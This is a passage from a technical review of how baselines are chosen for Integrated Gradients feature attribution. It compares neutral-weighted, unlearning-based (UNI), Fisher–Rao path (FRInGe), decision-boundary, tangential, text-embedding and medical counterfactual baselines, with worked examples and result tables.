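where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the gaps under the preliminary weights. In a made-up example with τ = 1, three training inputs have gaps of −1, 0 and 2:

| Gap | Preliminary weight | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|
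| −1 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The preliminary weights give an average gap of −0.19. The correction moves weight from the input below f₀ to the others, and the average gap becomes −0.26 + 2 × 0.13 = 0. The formula can produce negative weights, and setting them to zero would break the neutrality. Hentschel therefore solves the problem again, requiring that no weight be negative.

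This works only if f₀ lies between the lowest and highest predictions in the data. For a classifier, some weighted average of the logit vectors must equal the neutral logit vector. If the condition fails, Hentschel advises against forcing a baseline, because the failure suggests that the model is badly calibrated or that the data have changed since training.

A small bandwidth τ keeps only inputs that are nearly neutral, but the average then uses few of them. With a very large τ, the preliminary weights are all nearly equal, and the method becomes Expected Gradients with a small correction. According to theory, τ should shrink as the dataset grows, in proportion to n^(−1/5) for a single output, but this result does not provide a usable constant. Hentschel therefore uses a rule of thumb, setting τ to a low quantile of the absolute gaps, such as the fifth percentile. He recommends reporting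 the effective number of baselines, 1/Σwᵢ², with the results. This number is n for n equal weights and falls as the weight concentrates on fewer inputs.

### A regression with many neutral inputs

In Hentschel's regression, (x₁ − 1)² + x₂ with a neutral prediction of 2, the two terms don't interact. For a baseline (b₁, b₂), the attributions are therefore

IG₁ = (x₁ − 1)² − (b₁ − 1)² and IG₂ = x₂ − b₂

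The input (2, 1) has an output of 2, so it is itself neutral. The table shows its attributions from three single baselines and from two averages. The last row follows from the averages that Hentschel reports over a million simulated cases.

| Baseline | Output or average output | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral input (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
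| Neutral input (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected Gradients | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Canonical Integrated Gradients | 2 | about −0.56 | about 0.56 |

The attributions from the mean input add up to 1, because its output is one unit below neutral. The other four rows each add up to 0, but with different attributions in each row. Switching between the neutral inputs (1, 2) and (0, 1) even changes whether the features appear to matter at all.

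Expected Gradients compares the input with all the data. For the input, (x₁ − 1)² and x₂ are both 1, while their averages over the data are 2 and 0, so the attributions are −1 and 1. Over neutral inputs the averages are about 1.56 and 0.44, so comparing with those inputs gives smaller values, about −0.56 and 0.56. Hentschel calls the difference of 0.44 per feature a bias of Expected Gradients, but it is a bias only if one wants the comparison with neutral inputs. The values −1 and 1 correctly describe how the input differs from a random one.

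Under Expected Gradients, the variances of the two features' attributions across random baselines sum to 7, with 6 from the squared term and 1 from x₂. If the baselines are drawn only from neutral inputs, the sum is 1.83, because x₂ has to equal 2 − (x₁ − 1)², which rules out many extreme combinations. Averaging over m baselines divides the variance by m, so Expected Gradients needs 3.83 times as many baselines for the same precision.

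### Digits and house prices

On real data, the methods differed much less. Hentschel trained a small network on 1,257 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels, and explained its predictions for 540 others. The pixel importances from Canonical Integrated Gradients, averaged over the 540 images, had a correlation of 0.989 with those from Expected Gradients and 0.990 with those from the mean-image baseline. Their correlation with those from a black baseline was only 0.754.

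For single images the agreement was weaker. Expected Gradients and the mean image, the two alternatives to black, typically shared about four of the top five pixels with the canonical method. The top pixel was the same in 55% of the images for Expected Gradients and 59% for the mean image. On this evidence, one blurry average digit came as close to the neutral reference as an average over all the training images. The gain in precision was also small, with a median variance ratio of 1.08, compared with 3.83 in the synthetic regression.

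For the model of Ames house prices, based on 2,930 sales, the neutral log price is 12.014. The model's output averaged 12.002 over the 1,000 baselines of Expected Gradients. For a house with average features, the output was 11.948, which corresponds to a price about 6% below the neutral price. The corrected weights matched 12.014 exactly. Overall feature importance was again almost the same under every method, with correlations of 0.995 or more. But the most important feature differed between methods for 17% to 20% of the houses, which matters to someone who wants to know why a particular house received its valuation.

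Explaining 1,000 houses took 18.7 seconds with Expected Gradients and 1.5 seconds with the canonical method. Most of this saving comes from the number of baselines. Hentschel used 1,000 for Expected Gradients but only about 120 for the canonical method, after dropping the neutral inputs with the smallest weights. With all 1,465 training houses, the canonical method took 17.6 seconds. Expected Gradients with 120 random houses would presumably be about as fast as the reduced version but lose some precision, though the ratio of 1.08 for the digits suggests that the loss is sometimes very small. The weights offer a principled way to decide which baselines to drop. Even with only 17 houses, the correlation with the full calculation stayed above 0.992.

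### What averaging hides

An average can hide disagreement between baselines. In Hentschel's regression, the input (2, 1) gets attributions of 1 and −1 with the neutral input (1, 2) as the baseline, and −1 and 1 with the neutral input (−0.41, 0). These average to 0 and 0, the same attributions that the single baseline (0, 1) gives. A reader who sees only the average can't tell whether a feature makes no difference relative to any neutral input or makes large differences in opposite directions. Reporting the standard deviation across baselines next to each attribution would distinguish these cases, and it requires no extra gradient computations if the software computes the attributions for each baseline separately.

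Taking absolute values causes a related problem. Many summaries of feature importance average the size of the attributions over a dataset, ignoring their signs. With few baselines per case, random errors inflate this average because they can't cancel without their signs. A feature with a true attribution of zero in every case would still appear to have some importance. Hentschel therefore advises estimating each case precisely before taking absolute values.

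Nor does averaging repair the individual paths, since a path from one photograph to another still passes through unrealistic blends of the two.

### Neutral or merely ambiguous?

Hentschel describes the neutral inputs as realistic cases that the model treats as uninformative. But a neutral prediction can also come from strong evidence that cancels out, as in the linear classifier. For example, a large house in a cheap neighbourhood may have an average predicted price even though its size and location are both very informative, because they push the prediction in opposite directions.

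For house prices this does little harm. Small houses in expensive neighbourhoods are neutral too, and averaging over both kinds fairly represents houses at that price. This works for explaining why a house isn't valued at the average price, but not if the baseline is meant to represent a house we know nothing about.

With classifiers, the harder problem is finding neutral inputs at all. A real digit that a network can't classify confidently usually looks like two digits, such as a 4 and a 9, and the network still gives most of the other classes very low probabilities. Hentschel's digit classifier was 98.1% accurate, with a log loss of 0.062 on test images, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 94% for the correct digit. Few of the training images can have come near equal probabilities for all ten digits. Yet the full set of neutral weights had an effective size of 341 images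 out of 1,257, probably because the bandwidth rule adapts to the data. If even the closest 5% of images are far from neutral, τ is large, and confidently classified digits receive substantial weight. Their logits then average out to the neutral value, as +5 and −5 average out to 0.

The feasibility condition can't detect this, because a dataset with no neutral inputs satisfies it as long as the confident predictions surround the neutral one. The effective number of baselines can't detect it either, since it may be large only because τ is large. A more direct check is to look at the model's individual predictions for the most heavily weighted baselines. If the model is confident about nearly all of them, the reference is neutral only on average, and the method is closer to Expected Gradients than its definition suggests.

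## Computing a separate baseline for each input

When real inputs with a neutral prediction are scarce, another option is to change the photograph being explained until the model no longer makes a confident prediction. The changed copy serves as the baseline for that photograph alone.

When the baseline is an edited copy of the input, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is nonzero only where the image was edited. With an unrelated photograph, it would also include differences in sky or camera angle that the model may ignore. The path from an edited copy is also short, so IG samples gradients close to the input and avoids most of the unrealistic blends between unrelated pictures. Sampling close to the input matters when a model behaves differently in different regions of the input space. In the example adapted from Akhtar and Jalwana, gradients from another region changed the attributions.

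### Content that stays in the baseline

The main objection to using an edited copy of the input as the baseline is that most features stay the same, and IG gives zero attribution to every unchanged feature. This is harmless for features that don't affect the model's output, but a search can also leave important features unchanged.

Suppose a bird detector computes F = x₁x₂, where x₁ stands for a beak and x₂ for wings, and both are 1 in the photograph. Erasing the beak alone brings the output to 0, so a search that changes as few features as possible stops there. With the resulting baseline (0, 1), IG gives the beak an attribution of 1 and the wings 0, although the detector needs both. If the search erased the wings first, the attributions would be reversed.

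Gradient descent avoids these zeros because it lowers both features together. At (0.5, 0.5) the output is 0.25, and IG from that baseline gives each feature 0.375. But the size of an attribution depends on how far gradient descent moved the feature. In a linear model, the attributions are proportional to the squared weights whether or not a feature is present, as they were for the nearest neutral point.

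An edited copy is therefore suitable for finding which small changes to a photograph would undo the prediction, but less suitable for finding all the evidence in the photograph. It also makes photographs harder to compare, because each has its own baseline and two photographs with the same score can have different attribution totals.

### UNI: matching a network that has partly forgotten the image

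Choi and colleagues call their method UNI, for unlearning-based neural interpretations. They set three requirements for a baseline:

- It should be specific to the image, with a path of low curvature between the two, meaning that the gradient changes little along the way.
- It should reflect only the model's own biases, so it should lack the features that the model relies on.
- It should be less informative about the task than the image, so that the model's confidence rises along the path.

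None of these specifies a neutral prediction. UNI gets its target output by altering the network. Training lowers the loss L on an example by moving the weights θ against the gradient. For the photograph x and its class y, UNI takes one step the other way:

θ̂ = θ + η ∇L/‖∇L‖

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the step size η is 1. The result is a copy of the network that is less confident about this photograph. The idea comes from machine unlearning, in which researchers try to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model.

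UNI then returns to the original weights and searches for a small change δ to the photograph that makes the original network behave like the altered one. It minimises

KL(F(x; θ̂) ‖ F(x + δ; θ))

where F(x; θ) is the full list of class probabilities and KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two lists are equal. The search takes ten gradient steps and rescales δ to a length of 0.25 after each one. The baseline is x′ = x + δ, and ordinary IG runs from there to x with 15 steps.

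Choi and colleagues match every output instead of only the explained class's output, and they illustrate why with a curve made of three Gaussian bumps. After the unlearning step, four points had the target height, and two of them were close to the input. At one of those two, the other bumps also contributed to the height. Matching each bump's output separately led the search to the other nearby point.

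The short path also makes the numerical integral more accurate, because the bound on its error grows with the square of the distance between baseline and input. UNI's example maps looked much the same with 1, 15 or 30 steps. But a single step uses only the gradient at the input itself, where saturation is worst, so the attributions may not add up to the change in output even when the maps look similar.

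UNI can also violate implementation invariance, since its target depends on the weights and not just on the function they compute. Take two one-weight networks with logits wx and 10vx, where w = 1 and v = 0.1. They compute the same function, and both have a logit of 2 at x = 2. An unlearning step of length 1 lowers w to 0 and v to −0.9, which changes the logits to 0 and −18, so the target probabilities are 50% and practically zero, respectively. In networks with many features and classes, different targets will generally lead to different baselines.

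### What UNI removes from a photograph

Choi and colleagues tested UNI on ImageNet with six pretrained classifiers. The table shows the fraction by which each classifier's confidence fell from the photograph to the baseline, and the scores on the deletion and insertion tests over 10,000 images.

| Classifier | Fall in confidence | Deletion, IG | Deletion, UNI | Insertion, IG | Insertion, UNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
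| ResNet-18 | 82.3% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| EfficientNet-v2-small | 76.9% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 95.1% | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.7% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Swin-Tiny | 84.6% | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

The network loses most of its confidence even though the picture hardly changes. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 photograph, alters each value by about 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a sixth of one step in an 8-bit image. LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is zero for identical pictures, averaged 0.014 to 0.025 between photograph and baseline.

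Choi and colleagues describe such baselines as featureless. It seems more accurate to call them adversarial examples, since a person would still see the whole object. Their small test on language models supports this, because converting the baselines back into the nearest words gave the original prompts. The objection about hidden content therefore applies fully to UNI. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is −δᵢ, so it measures how far the search moved a pixel and is unrelated to what the pixel shows.

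UNI still did well on the standard tests, with the best insertion score of the seven methods on all six classifiers and the best deletion score on four. On the other two, Adversarial Gradient Integration, which follows adversarially constructed paths, was ahead by 0.01. The insertion gaps are much larger than the deletion gaps, but they depend on the image to which the test restores pixels. Choi and colleagues describe this image only as a featureless baseline. If it were UNI's own baseline, nearly the whole photograph would be present from the start.

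A third test, MuFidelity, correlates the total attribution of a random quarter of the pixels with the change in the model's confidence when those pixels change. UNI averaged between 0.06 and 0.18, and IG between 0.05 and 0.11. Guided IG scored higher than UNI on ConvNeXt-Tiny, 0.18 to 0.16. These correlations are low, and even a map unrelated to the model would score above zero because the test uses their absolute values.

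Choi and colleagues tested robustness by changing each colour value by at most 8/255 to disturb the attributions as much as possible without changing the predicted class. UNI was more stable than IG, but most of its top pixels still changed. Its maps before and after the attack had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.32, compared with 0.01 to 0.14 for IG, and 35% to 41% of its top 1,000 pixels stayed the same, compared with 15% to 26% for IG. The figures for ResNet-18 and Swin-Tiny are identical for every method in both robustness tables, which looks like a copying error, so the evidence probably covers five classifiers.

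The ablations in these experiments remove pixels rather than parts of UNI, so they don't show whether the unlearning step helps or whether any small perturbation that lowers the model's confidence would work as well.

### FRInGe: a path between probability distributions

FRInGe (Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients) also starts at the photograph, but its target is a fixed prediction. Martino and Tschiatschek use equal class probabilities, the neutral prediction that Tan had proposed. Tan's method searches for an input with that prediction by any route, whereas FRInGe first sets a route through the predictions and then changes the photograph to follow it.

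The route is the shortest path between the two probability distributions under the Fisher–Rao distance. The probabilities add up to 1, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The shortest path between two points on a sphere is an arc:

s(α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) √p + sin(αθ) √q] / sin θ

Here p is the starting prediction, q is the target, and θ is the angle between √p and √q. Squaring the coordinates of s(α) turns them back into probabilities. For the three-class prediction of 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7% from the first section, the halfway point to equal probabilities is 72.3%, 14.9% and 12.8%, whereas a plain average of the two would be 65.4%, 17.6% and 17.0%. Martino and Tschiatschek choose this distance because it is the only one, apart from rescaled versions of it, that stays the same when the data are re-encoded without losing information.

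FRInGe divides the arc into waypoints and changes the photograph a little to approach each one in turn. The obvious direction is the gradient g of the mismatch between the current prediction and the next waypoint. FRInGe adjusts it by solving

(G + λI + γ₁LᵀL) v = g + γ₂LᵀLx

and moves the image x a short distance along −v. The matrix G measures how strongly small changes to the image alter the class probabilities, so it discourages steps with needlessly large effects on the prediction. The λ term discourages large changes to the pixels. L compares each pixel with its neighbours, so the γ₁ term penalises rough changes and the γ₂ term smooths the image itself. The step has several limits, including one on the expected change in prediction and one on its Euclidean length in pixel space.

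FRInGe computes each pixel's attribution by summing over the steps of the resulting path. For each step, it multiplies the change in the pixel's value by the average of the gradients at the step's two ends. The path doesn't have to be straight, so the endpoint alone doesn't determine the attributions. A pixel whose value never changes along the path still gets zero attribution.

### How close FRInGe gets to equal probabilities

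The number of steps is fixed in advance and may be too small to reach the target of equal probabilities. Martino and Tschiatschek report the average remaining KL divergence from that target, but not the share of photographs that reach it. The divergence is 0 at the target and can't exceed log 1,000, or 6.91. The table gives this average without the Euclidean limit. It also gives the completeness error with and without the limit. This error is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the true change in the logit, as a share of that change.

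| Classifier | Completeness error, with limit | Completeness error, no limit | Remaining divergence, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.011 | 0.078 | 0.148 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.417 | 0.535 | 2.435 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.184 | 0.313 | 1.439 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.208 | 0.239 | 1.161 |
| VGG-19 | 0.014 | 0.258 | 0.188 |

On ResNet-18 and VGG-19, the paths without the limit end fairly close to equal probabilities. On ResNet-50, the divergence is 2.435, which means the output has the same entropy as equal probabilities over about 88 of the 1,000 classes. The main experiments use the limit, which tends to leave a larger divergence.

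Completeness therefore applies only to the change in output from the endpoint that FRInGe reaches, so the attributions don't explain the full difference from an undecided model. It is also only approximate. On ResNet-50, the sum of the attributions differs from that change by an average of 42%, so a user who reads them as amounts should check both the endpoint's probabilities and the sum.

### The two-class version

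Solving for each direction takes many passes through the network. On an H100 processor, FRInGe took from 44 seconds per image on VGG-19 to 319 seconds on ResNet-152, which was 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps.

FRInGe-B, the cheaper version, treats the prediction as having two classes, the explained class and everything else. With C classes, the target is a probability of 1/C for the explained class and 1 − 1/C for the rest. The prediction then depends on the image only through one number, the log-odds of the explained class. If u is the gradient of that number and p is the class's probability, the unsmoothed direction has a simple formula:

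v = βu / (λ + p(1 − p)‖u‖²)

where β depends on the distance to the next waypoint. With smoothing, some equations remain to be solved, but solving them doesn't require running the classifier.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared running times on 64 photographs with Inception-v3, using only about nine steps for both FRInGe and FRInGe-B. FRInGe-B took a median of 0.59 seconds and FRInGe 6.53, while IG with 300 steps took 2.51. But FRInGe-B had a completeness error of 0.478, compared with 0.055 for FRInGe and 0.010 for IG. At this setting, much of FRInGe-B's speed came from accepting an inaccurate sum of attributions.

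The two-class target is also much weaker. For 1,000 classes, FRInGe-B in effect goes back to the 2017 criterion of a near-zero score, and the baseline can still contain strong evidence for another class.

### Results on six ImageNet classifiers

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Besides deletion and insertion, they used Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which also tests whether the sizes of the attributions are right. In the insertion version, if pixels with 50% of the total attribution restore 90% of the confidence, the score at that point is 0.9 minus the gap of 0.4 between the two, or 0.5. Higher MAS insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

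| Classifier | MAS insertion, IG | MAS insertion, FRInGe | MAS insertion, FRInGe-B | Deletion, IG | Deletion, FRInGe | Deletion, FRInGe-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.443 | 0.597 | 0.601 | 0.178 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.516 | 0.648 | 0.635 | 0.226 | 0.161 | 0.122 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.577 | 0.679 | 0.660 | 0.278 | 0.228 | 0.165 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.588 | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.324 | 0.265 | 0.205 |
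| Inception-v3 | 0.673 | 0.761 | 0.743 | 0.271 | 0.240 | 0.208 |
| VGG-19 | 0.479 | 0.588 | 0.512 | 0.170 | 0.119 | 0.130 |

FRInGe beat all ten other methods on MAS insertion for every classifier except VGG-19, where BlurIG was slightly ahead. BlurIG follows a path from a blurred copy of the photograph to the sharp original. FRInGe came first on MAS deletion for only three of the six classifiers. BlurIG beat FRInGe on ordinary insertion and deletion for all six, possibly because these tests also use blurred pixels.

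FRInGe did better than IG on infidelity for every classifier, but about the same as most other methods. Infidelity tests whether the attributions predict the effect of small random changes to the input. In a stability test that made small changes to 64 photographs per classifier, FRInGe's attributions changed less than IG's on ResNet-18 and VGG-19 but more on the other four classifiers. The median change on Inception-v3 was nearly three times IG's.

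The ablations show that FRInGe's scores depend heavily on smoothing. Without it, the MAS insertion score on ResNet-18 fell from 0.597 to 0.399, and FRInGe scored below IG on five of the six classifiers, including ResNet-18. Unsmoothed FRInGe also scored slightly lower on all six than unsmoothed gradient steps towards the same waypoints, which don't use G. So neither the neutral target nor the Fisher–Rao geometry explains the improvement on its own. Smooth maps may also have an advantage in tests that blur the image. The comparison doesn't isolate each component, because Martino and Tschiatschek tuned the unsmoothed versions separately and didn't measure smoothing with plain gradient steps on the full set. They also chose the settings using some of the evaluation photographs.

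### Baselines on the decision boundary

For a model with two classes, the neutral inputs form the decision boundary, and Morasso and colleagues look for baselines there. They blend training samples to find many boundary points, then give each input the nearest one as its baseline. Unlike UNI and FRInGe, this method doesn't require editing the input. The same collection of boundary points can serve every input, so once it exists, finding a baseline takes only a lookup.

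They argue for a nearby baseline partly because a distant one makes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ nearly the same for different inputs. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1 and the boundary between two classes is at 0.5. With a baseline of −100, inputs of 0.2 and 0.8 have differences of 100.2 and 100.8, so they can get nearly the same attribution even though they belong to different classes. With a baseline of 0.5, the differences are −0.3 and 0.3.

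Morasso and colleagues also want the signs of the attributions to be usable, whereas many studies keep only absolute values. In their example, a classifier separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients using the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in the disease. An increase in volume that makes "healthy" more likely should get a positive attribution for that class, and a decrease that indicates disease should get a negative one. But using the nearest boundary point as the baseline tends to make every sign positive, as in the linear example, so only the average gradient shows whether a larger hippocampus would make "healthy" more likely.

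Using the nearest boundary point as the baseline can leave some of the input's features unchanged. In the bird detector, if the classes meet at an output of 0.25, the point (0.25, 1) lies on the boundary and leaves the wings unchanged. The nearest point, (0.5, 0.5), changes both features equally, but a finite collection may not contain it. With more than two classes, two can also tie without the prediction being uniform across all of them. An image halfway between "elephant" and "microscope" can have an entropy of 0.69, while the maximum for 1,000 classes is 6.9.

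### Choosing the baseline by the shape of the attributions

In *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025) choose a baseline for each input based on the attribution map that the baseline produces, not on the model's prediction for it. They assume that plausible images form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. The tangent space at an image contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and remain plausible. For a handwritten digit, one such change might be a thicker stroke.

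An attribution map has one number per pixel, so it is also a direction in pixel space. Simpson and colleagues measure the share of its squared length that lies in the tangent space:

μ = ‖π(A)‖² / ‖A‖²

where A is the attribution map and π(A) is its projection onto the tangent space. In two dimensions, with (1, 1) as the only tangent direction, the attributions (3, 1) have the projection (2, 2), so μ = 8/10 = 0.8. The search uses gradient descent to find a baseline that makes the part of A outside the tangent space as small as possible. The input itself is always a perfect but useless solution, because all its attributions are zero, so they exclude it. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since the quantity they minimise also approaches zero as the baseline approaches the input.

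Simpson and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and FER2013 faces, using a small convolutional classifier. To estimate the tangent spaces, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. On three example images, μ was between 0.92 and 0.95 with their baselines and between 0.05 and 0.24 with zero, noise and maximum-distance baselines. Because the search aims for a high μ, these results don't show that the attributions describe the model better. For the claim that people find attribution maps with a high μ more meaningful, they rely on earlier work, including a user study.

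They also set the level expected by chance at √(n/d), for n tangent directions and d pixel values. For a measure based on squared lengths, the correct value is n/d. On CIFAR-10, with n = 144 and d = 3,072, this lowers the chance level from 0.22 to 0.05, so a standard baseline that scores below 0.22 may still do better than chance.

The criterion can even hide differences between models. One example uses the linear models x₁ + 2x₂ and 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1), again with (1, 1) as the only tangent direction. The baseline (0, 0.5) gives the first model attributions of 1 and 1, and the baseline (2/3, 0) gives the second model the same. Both pairs of attributions have a perfect μ of 1, although the first model gives more weight to x₂ and the second gives more to x₁. The formal definition also requires the baseline to lie on the manifold. If the manifold is the line x₁ = x₂, neither model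 has a perfectly aligned baseline other than the input.

### What each method removes, keeps and costs

| Method | What it removes | What it can keep | Cost for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | Most of the model's confidence in the class | Nearly the whole visible picture | About 26 gradients |
| FRInGe | The preference for any class, as far as the steps allow | Content that has little effect on the probabilities | 44 to 319 seconds on an H100 |
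| FRInGe-B | The preference for the explained class | The same content, and evidence for other classes | 0.6 seconds in the fast setting on Inception-v3 |
| Nearest boundary point | The preference between two classes | Whatever it shares with the input | A lookup, after one search for the whole model |
| Tangential baseline | Attribution outside the tangent space | Any amount of evidence for the class | A gradient descent that recomputes IG as it goes, plus one autoencoder per dataset |

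UNI takes little compute because its search is short and its path needs few steps, but it changes the picture least. FRInGe's smoothing pushes the search towards broader, more visible changes, but the method takes much more compute. FRInGe is the only method here designed to search directly for a baseline where the model's prediction is spread evenly across many classes, though its endpoint still needs checking.

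The published scores don't show which of these methods gives the best attributions. UNI and FRInGe both have results for ResNet-18, but they come from different tests, and the same method can rank very differently from one test to another. In the comparison by Choi and colleagues, BlurIG has the worst deletion score of the seven methods, at 0.27 against 0.10 for IG (lower is better). In the comparison by Martino and Tschiatschek, BlurIG has the best deletion score of the ten methods compared with FRInGe, at 0.096 against 0.178 for IG.

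## Baselines for text, scientific and medical data, and internal layers

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs, where people can agree that a black image shows nothing. A word, a pressure reading or the activation of a hidden unit has no equally obvious blank value. For these, the value that represents absence depends on what the numbers mean and which values occurred in training.

### Text

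A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. IG can't follow a path between words, so it follows one between embeddings. If token i has the embedding eᵢ and the baseline embedding bᵢ, its attribution is

IGᵢ = (eᵢ − bᵢ) · ḡᵢ

where ḡᵢ is the average gradient for that embedding along the path. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

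The zero vector is the simplest choice for bᵢ, but it isn't the embedding of any token. The model therefore never receives it in training, and the output for it isn't necessarily neutral. The average embedding has the same problem because it doesn't correspond to a word either.

Other baselines use the embedding of a special token, such as the mask token, the padding token or, in some models, the token for words outside the vocabulary. The mask token suits BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words, because it stands for a missing word. But BERT's training texts each contained only a few masks, so a baseline made entirely of masks is unlike anything it was trained on. Padding tokens fill short texts up to a common length, and the software normally makes the model ignore them, so a padding baseline that the model doesn't ignore is unfamiliar too. Even when the baseline is the embedding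 of a real token, the points between it and the input's embedding usually don't correspond to any token.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested several of these baselines on classifiers for film reviews and toxic comments. They planted shortcuts in the training data, so they knew which tokens mattered. In the simplest case, a single made-up token determined the label. In the second, that token counted only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. They inserted the tokens into copies of real texts, which made each dataset 20% larger.

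On test texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, the resulting models were almost 100% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50% (chance level), so the planted tokens must have driven the predictions. The table shows IG's precision, which is the share of the one or two top-ranked tokens that were planted. The figures are averages over the three datasets, with IG applied to logits. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text in sequence.

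| Model and baseline | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, zero | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, mask token | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT, padding token | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| LSTM, zero | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LSTM, unknown-word token | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LSTM, padding token | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The mask token was clearly the best baseline for BERT, while zero did slightly better than the alternatives for the LSTM. So we can't judge how well zero works as a baseline just from the fact that no token has a zero embedding. Each result comes from a single training run. Bastings and colleagues also mention the average embedding but didn't test it.

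For BERT, IG from zero had the same precision, to two decimals, as multiplying the gradient by the embedding in all nine tests, so integrating along the path did not measurably improve precision. This is possibly because BERT rescales each embedding to a standard size early on. If IG shrinks the vector that enters this step, the output hardly changes along most of the path. Even the mask baseline did much worse than ranking tokens by the length of their gradient, which needs no baseline and scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on BERT.

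These are small classifiers by today's standards. Several recent studies of larger language models start the path from an altered prompt instead. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) does this to find where a model stores facts that need editing, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) does it to find what makes a model's stated confidence in its answers too high.

An altered prompt consists of real tokens and makes the comparison explicit. If the prompt asks for the capital of France and the baseline asks for the capital of Italy, IG on the embeddings explains why the model prefers Paris to Rome. As with edited photographs, everything the baseline shares with the input gets zero attribution, so the word "capital" gets none even though the answer depends on it.

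### Medical images

In medical data, a missing signal can be a sign of disease. A collapsed lung, for example, can show up on an X-ray as a missing boundary. Oesophageal manometry records pressure along the gullet during swallowing, and in some diseases the normal pressure waves are absent. A baseline of zeros then matches the input in the diseased region, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ removes attribution where a doctor would look.

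*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* requires the baseline to have a neutral score, be a plausible medical image, and be close to the input. An image of the same patient without the disease meets all three conditions.

The paper proves that with the perfect counterfactual baseline defined earlier, written CF*, all the attribution goes to the features that cause the prediction.

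Real healthy copies are rarely available, so the paper also limits how far the attributions from another baseline b can be from the ideal ones:

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; CF*)‖ ≤ (L‖x − CF*‖/2 + G) × ‖b − CF*‖

L limits how quickly the gradient changes, and G is the largest partial derivative on the paths. The proof considers the two things that change when CF* is replaced with b:

- The average gradient changes. At position α, the two paths are (1 − α)‖b − CF*‖ apart, so their gradients differ by at most L times that. Averaging over α gives the factor of 1/2.
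- The distance that each feature moves changes too, which contributes at most G‖b − CF*‖.

With L = 2, G = 1 and an input at distance 3 from CF*, the bracket equals 4. The error is then at most 2 for a baseline at distance 0.5 from CF* and at most 20 for one at distance 5. These are upper limits, so the closer baseline can still have the larger error. For example, suppose the model uses only the first of two features, F(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with CF* = (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). The baseline (0.5, 0) halves the attribution of x₁. The baseline (0, 10) is 20 times as far from CF* but gives the correct attributions, because the model ignores x₂, the only feature in which this baseline differs from CF*.

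To test the link between distance and error, the paper adds tumour-shaped objects to half of a set of healthy brain scans and trains a classifier to find them, so the original scans are exact counterfactuals. The attributions get gradually worse as the baseline moves from the original scan through generated approximations to zeros.

For real patients, a generative model has to produce the healthy copy. The paper tries two kinds:

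- A variational autoencoder compresses the image into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier sees a healthy patient, and turns it back into an image.
- A diffusion model adds noise to the image and then removes it while aiming for a healthy result. It doesn't consult the classifier, so it can't simply find an adversarial change that fools it.

The table gives the share of total attribution that fell outside the diseased region marked on each image. Lower is better.

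| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Expected Gradients, 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Expected Gradients, 50 healthy training images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Healthy copy, diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Healthy copy, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| No IG, input minus autoencoder copy | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

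Using images of other healthy people as baselines hardly helps, so most of the gain comes from using the same patient's anatomy. The last row shows that the edited pixels alone don't account for the gain. Generated copies differ from the input in many small ways, and IG gives little weight to differences that have little effect on the classifier's output.

Even with the best baselines, 60% to 85% of the attribution lies outside the marked region. On chest X-rays, where the generated copies were sometimes unrealistic, a blurred copy did about as well as a generated one. The marked region shows where the disease is, which may not be the part of the image the classifier uses. When the researchers removed all attribution outside the marked region from the zero-baseline map, the resulting map did not do consistently well on deletion tests. Either the classifier uses other parts of the image or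 the replaced pixels distort the test, and the experiment cannot show which.

### Particle collisions

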